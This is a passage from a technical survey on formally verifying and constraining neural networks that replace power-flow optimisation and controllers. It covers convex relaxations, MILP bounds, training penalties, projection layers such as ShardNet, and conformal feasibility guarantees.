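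The equations also exclude any demand for which the predicted settings have no power-flow solution. As printed, the program fixes the active and reactive power at every node, which gives one more equation than there are unknown voltage values. Unless the code lets one generator absorb the difference, the solver searches only those demands for which the predicted generation exactly equals demand plus losses.

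Comparing the network with the true optimum is harder too. The KKT conditions identify the optimum exactly for the DC problem, as Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis note in their paper on it, but for the AC problem they are only necessary and can also hold at local optima that are not the best overall. A two-level program could therefore overstate the network's error.

### Comparing a network with the equations it imitates

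*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, by Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, addresses an easier problem. Its networks take the voltages as inputs and predict quantities determined by them, such as the power at each node and the squared current on each line. The true values are explicit quadratic functions of the same inputs, so the program needs no quadratic equations. It maximises the difference between the true value and the prediction, subject to linear constraints and the network's yes/no variables. *Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees* (2024) also develops and verifies networks for the AC power-flow equations.

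The direction of the error matters. Suppose the true law is x² for x between −1 and 1, and a network approximates it by |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

- The overestimate, |x| − x², has a single peak on each linear piece of the network. Two convex problems find its maximum, 0.25, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5.
- The underestimate, x² − |x|, is a bowl on each piece, so its maximum of 0 is at the ends. With hundreds of voltages instead of one input, there are far too many corners to check.

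Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis relax both the yes/no variables and the squares. In the example, a new variable X replaces x², with the convex condition X ≥ x². This condition alone doesn't bound the underestimate, because X has no upper limit. They add limits, known as *Sherali–Adams cuts*, by multiplying pairs of valid inequalities. Since 1 − x and 1 + x are both non-negative, so is their product, which gives X ≤ 1 and a bound of 1 on the underestimate.

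Multiplying the network's own inequalities improves it further. Let h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), both between 0 and 1. Multiplying h1 ≥ 0 by 1 − h1 ≥ 0 gives h1² ≤ h1, and likewise h2² ≤ h2. The product h1·h2 is also non-negative. Since x = h1 − h2,

x² = h1² + h2² − 2·h1·h2 ≤ h1 + h2 = |x|.

The bound is now exactly 0. The relaxed program has a separate variable for each product, so all these steps are linear.

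The difficulty is the number of possible cuts. A program for the 14-node grid has 398 linear constraints and therefore 398² = 158,404 products. The method, *sequential targeted tightening*, solves the relaxation, adds the cuts that the solution violates most, and repeats. In one example, adding 32 cuts over four rounds made about 2,500 others hold as well. Each round gives a valid bound that is at least as tight as the last.

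The test networks had one hidden layer, which learned corrections to a linear approximation of the equations. Loads could vary by 50% in either direction. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis ran ten rounds of their method, then gave Gurobi the same time on the original problem. The table shows Gurobi's bound divided by theirs, for the power at five highly connected nodes in each grid. A ratio above 1 means Gurobi's bound was looser.

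| Nodes | Hidden neurons | Active power, mean (range) | Reactive power, mean (range) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 10.1 (0.98 to 24) | 8.5 (1.5 to 13.2) | 12 s |
| 57 | 50 | 3.7 (0.29 to 8.0) | 2.1 (0.37 to 6.5) | 274 to 325 s |
| 118 | 75 | 2.2 (0.48 to 5.9) | 0.91 (0.4 to 1.8) | 773 to 836 s |
| 200 | 100 | 949 (5.4 to 1,880) | 273 (1.8 to 617) | 2,297 to 2,560 s |

The new method usually gave tighter bounds, but Gurobi's were tighter at some nodes in the three smaller grids. Both bounds are valid, so a user could run both methods and keep the lower bound. The very large ratios for the 200-node grid probably mean that Gurobi had barely improved on its first relaxation when time ran out.

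These ratios don't show how close either bound is to the true error. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis deliberately don't assess the quality of the bounds, since what counts as good enough depends on the application. A comparison with the true error is possible in one test, the overestimate of a squared voltage in the 57-node grid. The quadratic part there is convex, as in the example, and Gurobi found the exact answer, while the new method took almost 100 times as long to get within 5% of it.

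Scaling is a problem for both approaches. The largest relaxation used a 599 by 599 matrix of variables, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis expect much larger ones to be impractical. Rounding was their greatest difficulty. Even after they loosened the solver's tolerances to 10^−6, some runs had trouble converging.

### Networks that predict the voltages

Giraud and colleagues return to optimal power flow and avoid the quadratic equations by changing what the network predicts. They compare two designs.

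A *power network* predicts the generators' active power and voltage, and a conventional solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. This guarantees that supply meets demand. However, the solver iterates until it converges, so bound propagation can't pass through it and only the generator limits can be verified.

A *voltage network* predicts the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every node. All other quantities follow from explicit formulas, so a verifier can check every limit, and it can ignore most of the outputs when checking any one of them. For example, the current on a line depends only on the voltages at its two ends. The voltage network also needs no power-flow solver, so it is up to 60,397 times as fast as solving the full problem, compared with 140 times for the power network.

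The disadvantage is that the predicted voltages don't exactly match the requested demand. On the 793-node grid, the ordinary voltage network met 99.2% of the active demand overall but only 89.5% node by node, because errors at different nodes partly cancel in the total. For reactive demand, the node-by-node figure was 81.7%. A certificate for this network therefore applies to the state it predicts. If the operator applies the predicted generator settings to the actual demand, the grid will settle at different voltages, which the certificate doesn't cover.

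To find the worst violation, Giraud and colleagues repeatedly used α,β-CROWN to check whether the violation stays below a given threshold, halving the range of possible thresholds each time. If a check ran out of time, they tried a higher threshold, so the final number is always a valid upper bound. The search stopped after 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones.

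The table shows the largest violations for the voltage networks in per unit, where normal voltages are close to 1. The "penalised" networks were trained with an extra term that reduces the proven bounds.

| Nodes | Line current: ordinary, in tests | Ordinary, proven bound | Penalised, proven bound | Voltage: ordinary, in tests | Ordinary, proven bound | Penalised, proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
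| 57 | 0.00 | 10.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.00 | 8.25 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 5.28 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.09 | 38.33 | 2.12 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The bounds for the ordinary networks are too loose to be informative. For the 793-node grid, the bound on the active-power violation was 3,820 per unit, which is 382,000 MW at the usual reference value of 100 MVA. The grid's total load is 13,218 MW.

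Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first complete verification of all operating limits for large networks of this kind. "Verification" here means obtaining a bound for every limit, and most of their bounds are above zero. Only the penalised network for the 57-node grid has a proof that no line is ever overloaded. A voltage bound of 0.35 would allow an error about a third as large as the normal voltage, and they acknowledge that the bound may have to fall further before widespread use.

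Part of the difficulty comes from the grid itself, because the current on a line is the voltage difference between its ends divided by the line's impedance, which can be very small. In the paper's example, a line with an impedance of 0.0002 turns a voltage error of 0.01 into a current error of about 50 per unit. A verifier's bounds on the voltages widen in the same way when they are converted to bounds on the current.

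Shrinking the input domain brought nearly all of the power networks' violations close to zero, but the voltage networks still had substantial violations. Giraud and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to loose bounds on the products, but some may be real. Such bounds become exact as the domain shrinks to a point, and the penalised network for the 300-node grid exceeded a generator limit by 3.70 per unit on a test sample.

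### The ml4acopf benchmark

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed the verification competition's AC problem, ml4acopf. It was already part of the 2023 competition, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), and appeared again in 2025 and 2026.

Each network has two parts. The first is an ordinary ReLU network that predicts a solution to the optimal power flow problem from the active and reactive loads. The second calculates, rather than learns to predict, how far that solution violates the grid's constraints. It uses squares, sines, cosines and the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. The complete network therefore outputs violations, and the claim to verify is that an output stays below a tolerance.

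Ladner and colleagues explain that the physics is inside the network because the competition's file format had no trigonometric functions. This also lets a verifier check the network without being designed for power grids, as long as it can bound each operation.

The benchmark checks four types of constraint:

- *Power balance.* The net power at each node equals the sum of the flows on its lines.
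- *Thermal limits.* The flow on each line stays within its limits.
- *Generation limits.* Each generator's active and reactive power stay within their ranges.
- *Voltage limits.* The size of the voltage at each node stays within its range.

A predicted solution will almost never satisfy the power balance exactly, which is why the claims allow a tolerance.

The input domain is a small region around one set of loads for which a valid solution is known. A proof for this region is much weaker than the guarantee for the whole operating range that Giraud and colleagues attempted. The benchmark's designers also adjusted the size of the region and the tolerance until a simple gradient-based attack no longer found a counterexample. A false proof could go unnoticed as a result, as with other benchmarks that leave out easy counterexamples.

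### Smooth neurons

A MILP can't represent a sigmoid or a sine exactly, because these curves have no linear pieces. The same applies to networks whose hidden neurons use a smooth function instead of a ReLU. A verifier can still enclose each curve in a convex relaxation.

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), curves upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Its tightest concave upper bound is a straight line from the left end of the range to the point where the line is tangent to the curve, and the curve itself from there on. If z runs from −4 to 4, the line touches the curve at about z = 1.54. At z = 0, the bound is 0.60, while the true value is 0.5.

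This relaxation depends only on z, so it has the same weakness as the big-M relaxation of a ReLU. Suppose z = x1 + x2, with both inputs between −2 and 2. At the corner (2, −2), z is 0 and the relaxation allows a value of 0.60. A relaxation that uses the inputs separately can require the true value there, as the convex hull does for a ReLU.

Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, show how to calculate the tightest such relaxation for any convex or S-shaped function of a weighted sum over a box. This extends the work of Anderson, Huchette and colleagues on ReLUs. After rescaling, every input runs from 0 to 1 and every weight is positive. To find the upper bound at a point x, the method follows these steps:

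1. If z at x is at or beyond the value where the line touches the curve, the bound is the function itself.
2. Otherwise, move x directly away from the corner where all inputs are 0 until one input reaches 1. If z at this new point has reached the touching value, the bound at x is given by the straight line.
3. If not, the new point lies on a face of the box where one input is fixed at 1. Find the bound there by the same method, with one input fewer, and interpolate between that value and the function's value at the corner.

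In the example, the corner (2, −2) becomes (1, 0) after rescaling. One input is already 1 and z is 0, below 1.54, so the method moves to step 3. On that face, the point is at the lower end of the remaining input's range, so the bound equals the true value, 0.5.

With n inputs, the method needs at most n one-dimensional calculations, even when the relaxation has a complicated curved surface. The sine of an angle difference is also S-shaped between −180° and 180°, so the same construction could bound the sine terms in the AC equations, but not their products with the voltages.

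Branch and bound can tighten these relaxations by splitting the range of z. GenBaB, a 2025 method now part of α,β-CROWN, chooses the splitting points to make the relaxations as tight as possible. Splitting the sigmoid's range at 0 removes the error there and reduces the error at z = −1 from about 0.19 to 0.11. For a ReLU, one split at zero makes the relaxation exact, but for a smooth curve, some error remains after any finite number of splits. Given enough time, a verifier can therefore prove a claim that holds with some margin, but it may never prove or disprove a claim where the output exactly reaches the limit.

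## Changing the network instead (2019–2026)

If a check takes too long or finds a large violation, an engineer can change the network. They can train it to be easier to check or to have smaller worst-case violations. They can also add a final step to the network that corrects any output that would violate a constraint.

### A penalty for unstable neurons

Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. The method in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* adds a penalty to that error for each hidden neuron with bounds l and u:

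−tanh(1 + l·u).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If the neuron is stable, l and u have the same sign, so their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If it is unstable, the product is negative and the penalty rises towards 1. Counting the unstable neurons would be simpler, but the count changes only in jumps, so the training procedure can't use it to work out which way to move the weights.

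The bounds come from interval arithmetic on a small box around each training image. Interval arithmetic may treat a stable neuron as unstable but never the reverse, so every unstable neuron receives the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues tested the penalty on networks that already had few nonzero weights, using the verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. For MNIST images with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the penalty cut the average check from 6.43 seconds to 0.49 seconds. The share of images proved safe within two minutes rose from 91.58% to 94.33%, perhaps partly because fewer checks ran out of time. Across all their tests, the penalty made checks 4 to 13 times faster. They report that accuracy on MNIST stayed at the level of the best methods of the time.

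On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, checks were quick, averaging 22 seconds, but the verifier proved only 20.27% of images safe.

### Penalising a loose relaxation

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, April 2026) proposed training penalties for networks that replace a complicated function inside an optimisation problem. The MILP for such a network covers the whole input domain, so the neuron bounds are much wider than in a small box around one image.

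- The *bound-width penalty* is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons. It reduces the constants in the big-M formulation.
- The *stability penalty* averages the smaller of −l and u for unstable neurons, and counts stable ones as zero. It measures how far the nearer bound has to move to make the neuron stable.
- The *gap penalty* fixes the input at a training sample, relaxes the yes/no variables and measures how far the relaxed output can move from the true one.

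In the two-neuron example, each neuron has a bound width of 4 and a distance to stability of 2. At the input (0, 0), the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows each neuron to output 1, so the gap is 2 when maximising. The gap is 0 when minimising because both outgoing weights are positive.

The gap penalty requires solving a linear program for each sample it uses. The solver's multipliers give the effect of weight changes on the relaxed optimum. For example, the multiplier of the equation that defines a neuron's z gives the effect of changing that neuron's added constant. This calculation treats l and u as fixed, although they also depend on the weights. Adding the bound-width penalty roughly compensates for this.

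Tsay trained networks to imitate three standard test functions with two inputs, then used Gurobi to find each network's minimum. The table covers networks with five layers of 25 neurons. The test error is the mean squared error relative to that of networks trained without a penalty, averaged over the three functions. The other results are for the Ackley function, the hardest of the three.

| Penalty | Weight of the penalty | Relative test error | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solving time |
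|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.00 | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 s |
| sum of absolute weights | 0.0001 | 32.9 | 123 | 89 | 1,304 s |
| tanh penalty of Xiao and colleagues | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 125 | 741 | over 1,800 s |
| stability | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 101 | 12.7 | 492 s |
| bound width | 0.0001 | 0.78 | 99 | 8.5 | 470 s |
| gap | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 125 | 0.02 | 592 s |
| bound width and gap | 0.0001 | 0.89 | 100 | 0.00 | 2.5 s |
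| bound width and gap | 0.001 | 3.75 | 64 | 0.00 | 0.2 s |

The gap penalty nearly eliminated the gap but left every neuron unstable, and the solver still took ten minutes. Combining it with the bound-width penalty reduced the time to 2.5 seconds without increasing the average test error. Tsay reports speed-ups of up to four orders of magnitude, but the largest came with stronger penalties that made the networks less accurate.

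The tanh penalty barely helped, probably because it is almost flat when the bounds are wide. For a neuron with bounds of −2 and 2, raising the lower bound to −1.9 reduces the tanh penalty by only about 0.002, but reduces the distance to stability by 0.1. The comparison may also be unfair, because the penalties differ in size but were tested with the same weights. Even at the largest weight, 0.01, the tanh penalty hadn't increased the error, so a larger weight might have worked better.

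A second experiment shows why solving time should be judged together with accuracy. The networks predicted the cost of serving customers from a choice of which of 50 facilities to open. With five layers and no penalty, solving the MILP took 702 seconds. A strong bound-width penalty reduced this to 0.19 seconds and slightly improved the predictions. On two-layer networks, a strong penalty on the sum of absolute weights gave the shortest time, 0.03 seconds, but it did so by making the networks almost constant, which also made the prediction error about ten times as large.

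The bound-width and stability penalties multiplied training time by 1.4 to 3, and penalties that included the gap multiplied it by 4 to 11. The largest network had only 250 hidden neurons. Tsay computed the neuron bounds with interval arithmetic, so tightening them with linear programs might have made the unpenalised networks easier too.

### Physics in the training loss

A network that is easy to check can still break its limits. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried to reduce the violations themselves by adding the conditions for optimal power flow to the training. Their loss has three parts, each with its own weight:

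- the error in the predicted generator settings,
- the error in the predicted multipliers of the KKT conditions, which come from a second network,
- the total amount by which the two predictions fail to satisfy the KKT conditions.

The third part can be computed without the correct answer. In the triangle grid, suppose the first network predicts 15 MW for generator B at a demand of 100 MW, and the second predicts multipliers of μ = 0 and ν = 20. The limit b ≥ 2d − 180 requires 20 MW, so the prediction is 5 MW too low. The condition ν·(b − 2d + 180) = 0 is off by 100. Both discrepancies are zero at the optimum, b = 20, so reducing them moves the network towards it.

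Training could therefore use 50,000 unsolved demand patterns as well as those with known solutions. The second network is needed only during training, so it does not make the MILP larger.

Three simpler versions penalised only breaches of the generator limits, using the absolute value, the square or an exponential of the breach. The printed formula reverses the signs of these terms, so it penalises generators for staying within their limits. The results suggest that the code uses the correct signs. The table gives the worst-case violations the solver found, in MW.

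| Nodes | Limit | No penalty | Absolute | Square | Exponential | All KKT conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | generator | 365 | 265 | 195 | 144 | 133 |
| 39 | line | 146 | 63 | 68 | 87 | 54 |
| 118 | generator | 572 | 246 | 209 | 177 | 209 |
| 118 | line | 252 | 131 | 94 | 114 | 95 |
| 162 | generator | 1,725 | 861 | 792 | 672 | 696 |
| 162 | line | 1,224 | 1,193 | 1,209 | 657 | 475 |

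Even the absolute penalty reduced the worst generator violation by at least 25% on every grid, and including all the KKT conditions reduced it by about 60% to 64%. Compared with the absolute penalty, the exponential penalty reduced the violation by at least another 20% in all cases, but the square penalty reduced it by only 8% on the 162-node grid. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis are therefore wrong to state that higher-order penalties achieved a further reduction of at least 20% in all cases.

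On the same grid, the absolute and square penalties reduced the worst line violation by less than 3%. Both penalties concern only generators, so they don't directly affect the lines. With all the KKT conditions, the worst-case extra cost on this grid rose from 58% to 69%, although according to the paper's text it improved on all three grids.

A network with a smaller average violation can have a larger worst-case violation. On the 118-node grid, including all the KKT conditions reduced the worst generator violation from 572 to 209 MW but raised the average violation on unseen samples from 0.66 to 3.01 MW.

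Part of the improvement may come from selection, because Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried several weights for the loss terms and reported the networks with the smallest worst-case generator violation. Training also took almost three times as long, and someone still has to run the MILP afterward to measure the remaining violations. The smallest generator violation in the table, 133 MW, is about 2% of the 39-node grid's maximum demand.

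### Clipping and the balancing generator

The simplest way to enforce limits on an output is to clip it. Two ReLUs per output are enough, as in the controller of the one-state example. The clipped output stays within the limits for any weights and any input.

But total generation must also equal demand. Suppose generators A, B and C can each produce up to 100 MW, and demand is 250 MW. A is the slack generator, which supplies whatever demand B and C don't meet. The network predicts 130 MW for B and 40 MW for C.

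| | A (slack) | B | C | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before clipping | 80 | 130 | 40 | 30 MW, at B |
| after clipping | 110 | 100 | 40 | 10 MW, at A |

Clipping brings B within its limit but leaves supply 30 MW short of demand. Making up the difference pushes A over its own limit. Clipping A as well would leave 10 MW of demand unmet, even though C has 60 MW to spare. In a large grid, the slack generator has to make up for the cuts to all the other generators. It already had the largest violation in about half of the networks that Venzke and colleagues tested in 2020.

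Clipping doesn't enforce the line limits either. In the triangle grid, the prediction of 15 MW is within B's range, so clipping leaves it unchanged and the limited line still carries 61.7 MW, above its 60 MW limit. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also warn that enforcing generator limits on a prediction can make the solution more expensive.

The clipped network is still a ReLU network, so a MILP can calculate the largest violation that remains at the slack generator or on a line.

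### Projection layers

Clipping handles each output separately, whereas a *projection* handles all the constraints together by replacing the network's output with the nearest permitted one. HardNet, which Min and Azizan introduced in 2024, uses a projection as its last layer. Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, describe the version for convex constraints. If the network proposes v for the input x, the layer returns the solution of

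minimise the distance from y to v, subject to A(x)·y ≤ b(x).

The matrix A and the vector b can depend on the input. The layer computes the correction by solving a small convex optimisation problem with a quadratic objective every time the network runs. The gradients of the solution can be computed, so the network can be trained with the correction in place.

Suppose the network predicts the output of both generators in the triangle grid and proposes 90 MW for A and 15 MW for B when demand is 100 MW. The total is 5 MW too high, and B produces too little to keep the line within its limit. The nearest permitted pair is 80 MW for A and 20 MW for B, which satisfies the power balance, the generator limits and the line limit.

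The projection takes time during operation. In the DC model, it has the same constraints as the optimal power flow problem that the network is meant to replace, so solving it may take about as long. The network saves the most time when its proposals usually satisfy the constraints already, because the computer can confirm this with a few multiplications and skip the projection.

The layer also needs at least one permitted output for every input. For the plant with next state 2x + u and commands u between −1 and 1, the layer can keep the state between −1 and 1 at x = 0.8 by restricting the command to between −1 and −0.6. If the designer relaxes the state limits to −1.2 and 1.2, the command at x = 1.2 would have to be −1.2 or lower. The plant's lowest command is −1, so the layer has no permitted output for that input.

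### ShardNet and its learned safe set

Some permitted sets aren't convex. A vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side might have permitted steering commands from −1 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 1, but none in between. ShardNet, published in June 2026, handles sets made of several polyhedra. A second network estimates the distance from the proposed command to each polyhedron, and the layer projects the command onto the polyhedron with the smallest estimate. The layer skips empty polyhedra and leaves permitted commands unchanged.

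If the second network is wrong, the layer may turn a command of 0.1 into −0.2 instead of 0.2. Both −0.2 and 0.2 are permitted, so a poor estimate affects performance but not safety.

Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a double integrator (a position and a speed) that had to stay in a region made of two polyhedra. The network had to imitate a simple linear controller as closely as the region allowed. Ordinary training gave an error of 8 × 10^−6, but many states left the region. An earlier method that repairs a network after training removed the violations but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet had no violations throughout training and reached an error of 0.3.

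In harder problems, nobody can write down the safe region, so a network Q has to learn it. For each state and command, Q returns a number, and the pair counts as safe if the number is zero or less. Since Q is a ReLU network, its safe pairs form a union of polyhedra that ShardNet can use. But the controller is only as safe as Q, which must meet two conditions:

- Every state in a safe pair obeys the limits of the task.
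- After every safe pair, the next state has at least one safe command.

One MILP can check the first condition. The second is a two-level problem because the solver has to look for a state from which every command fails. Chung and Kousik avoid solving it directly.

1. They train another ReLU network to guess the best next command, and a MILP looks for a safe pair after which the guessed command is unsafe. If there is none, the second condition holds.
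2. If the solver finds such a pair, another MILP calculates the truly best command for that one next state.
3. If even the best command is unsafe, the counterexample is real and they retrain Q. If it is safe, the guess was wrong and they retrain the guessing network.

The new procedure builds on a method that skips the second step and also corrects Q after false alarms, which shrinks the safe region unnecessarily. On a double integrator, with 64 hidden neurons in Q, the new procedure took 113 rounds instead of 444 and produced a safe region three times as large. The first MILP ignores violations below a small threshold, so the proof does not rule them out.

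The controllers were then tested in 3,000 simulated runs of ten steps each. No run broke a limit with either verified version of Q, but 0.667% of runs did with the original, unverified Q, even though the projection layer was the same.

Repair may fail, since correcting one counterexample may create another. The method also scales poorly. Even for this plant with two state variables, the safe set consisted of 5,325 to 13,251 polyhedra, depending on the version of Q.

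### Building a constraint in or checking it afterwards

If a designer can state a constraint and compute the correction in time, building the constraint into the network makes it hold for every input that has a permitted output, even outside the domain that a verifier would have checked. This requires no search, so the network can be any size and use any kind of neuron. Rounding can still violate the constraint, because a projected output often lies exactly on a limit, but a small safety margin can prevent this.

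Many requirements don't fit this form. The AC line limits in a power grid depend on voltages through non-convex equations. Chung and Kousik note that existing layers for general nonlinear constraints approach the permitted set step by step and may stop slightly outside it. Output stability and monotonicity are requirements on how the outputs for two inputs compare, but a projection layer processes one input at a time.

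An output can satisfy every limit and still cost more than necessary. At a demand of 80 MW, the triangle grid doesn't need generator B. If the network assigns 10 MW to B, every limit holds and a projection changes nothing, but the solution costs 200 per hour more than the optimum. The two-level MILP of Venzke and colleagues measures this kind of error.

Checking after training also works on ReLU networks trained by someone else, and it doesn't slow the network down when it runs. For a power grid in the DC model, the two approaches work well together. The designer can clip the generator outputs, which takes almost no computation, and use a MILP to find out whether the slack generator and the lines still need a correction.

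### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Projection and MILP checks both apply to constraints that someone can write down. Sometimes the true constraint is unknown and a network has to learn it from data, for example to predict whether a chemical process will meet its specification. An optimiser using the network tends to pick settings where the network's predictions are too optimistic. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) add a safety margin to account for this in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*. The margin is based on *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that measures a model's errors on data it wasn't trained on.

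Suppose a network predicts the flow on a line with a 60 MW limit, and a second model estimates the size of the network's error for each input. The calculation uses 99 new measurements.

1. For each measurement, divide the network's actual error by the estimated error.
2. Sort the 99 ratios and take the 90th smallest, which suits a target of 90%. Suppose it is 2.5.
3. Accept a setting only if the prediction plus 2.5 times its estimated error is at most 60 MW. If the estimated error is 1 MW, the prediction must not exceed 57.5 MW.

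If a new case comes from the same source as the measurements, the true flow has at least a 90% probability of lying within the margin. Under an additional assumption, Ovalle and colleagues prove that any setting the optimiser can choose meets the true constraint with at least the target probability. The MILP contains only the two models, so it doesn't grow with the amount of data.

Unlike a MILP check of the network alone, this guarantee covers the network's error about the real system. But it is weaker than a proof. At a target of 90%, one setting in ten may break the limit, and the guarantee doesn't restrict by how much. It also depends on the additional assumption that, once we know whether a setting truly meets the constraint, its acceptance gives no further information about whether the margin contains the true value.

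Much depends on that assumption. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 possible settings truly meet the limit. A 90% margin can fail for 99 of the other 990, and the optimiser could accept all 99. Even if it also accepts the 10 good settings, more than 90% of the accepted ones would break the limit. The assumption has to rule out such cases, and an engineer who doesn't know the true constraint can't easily check it. An optimiser also searches for extreme settings, where measurements are often scarce, whereas a MILP proof covers every input in the domain, however rare.
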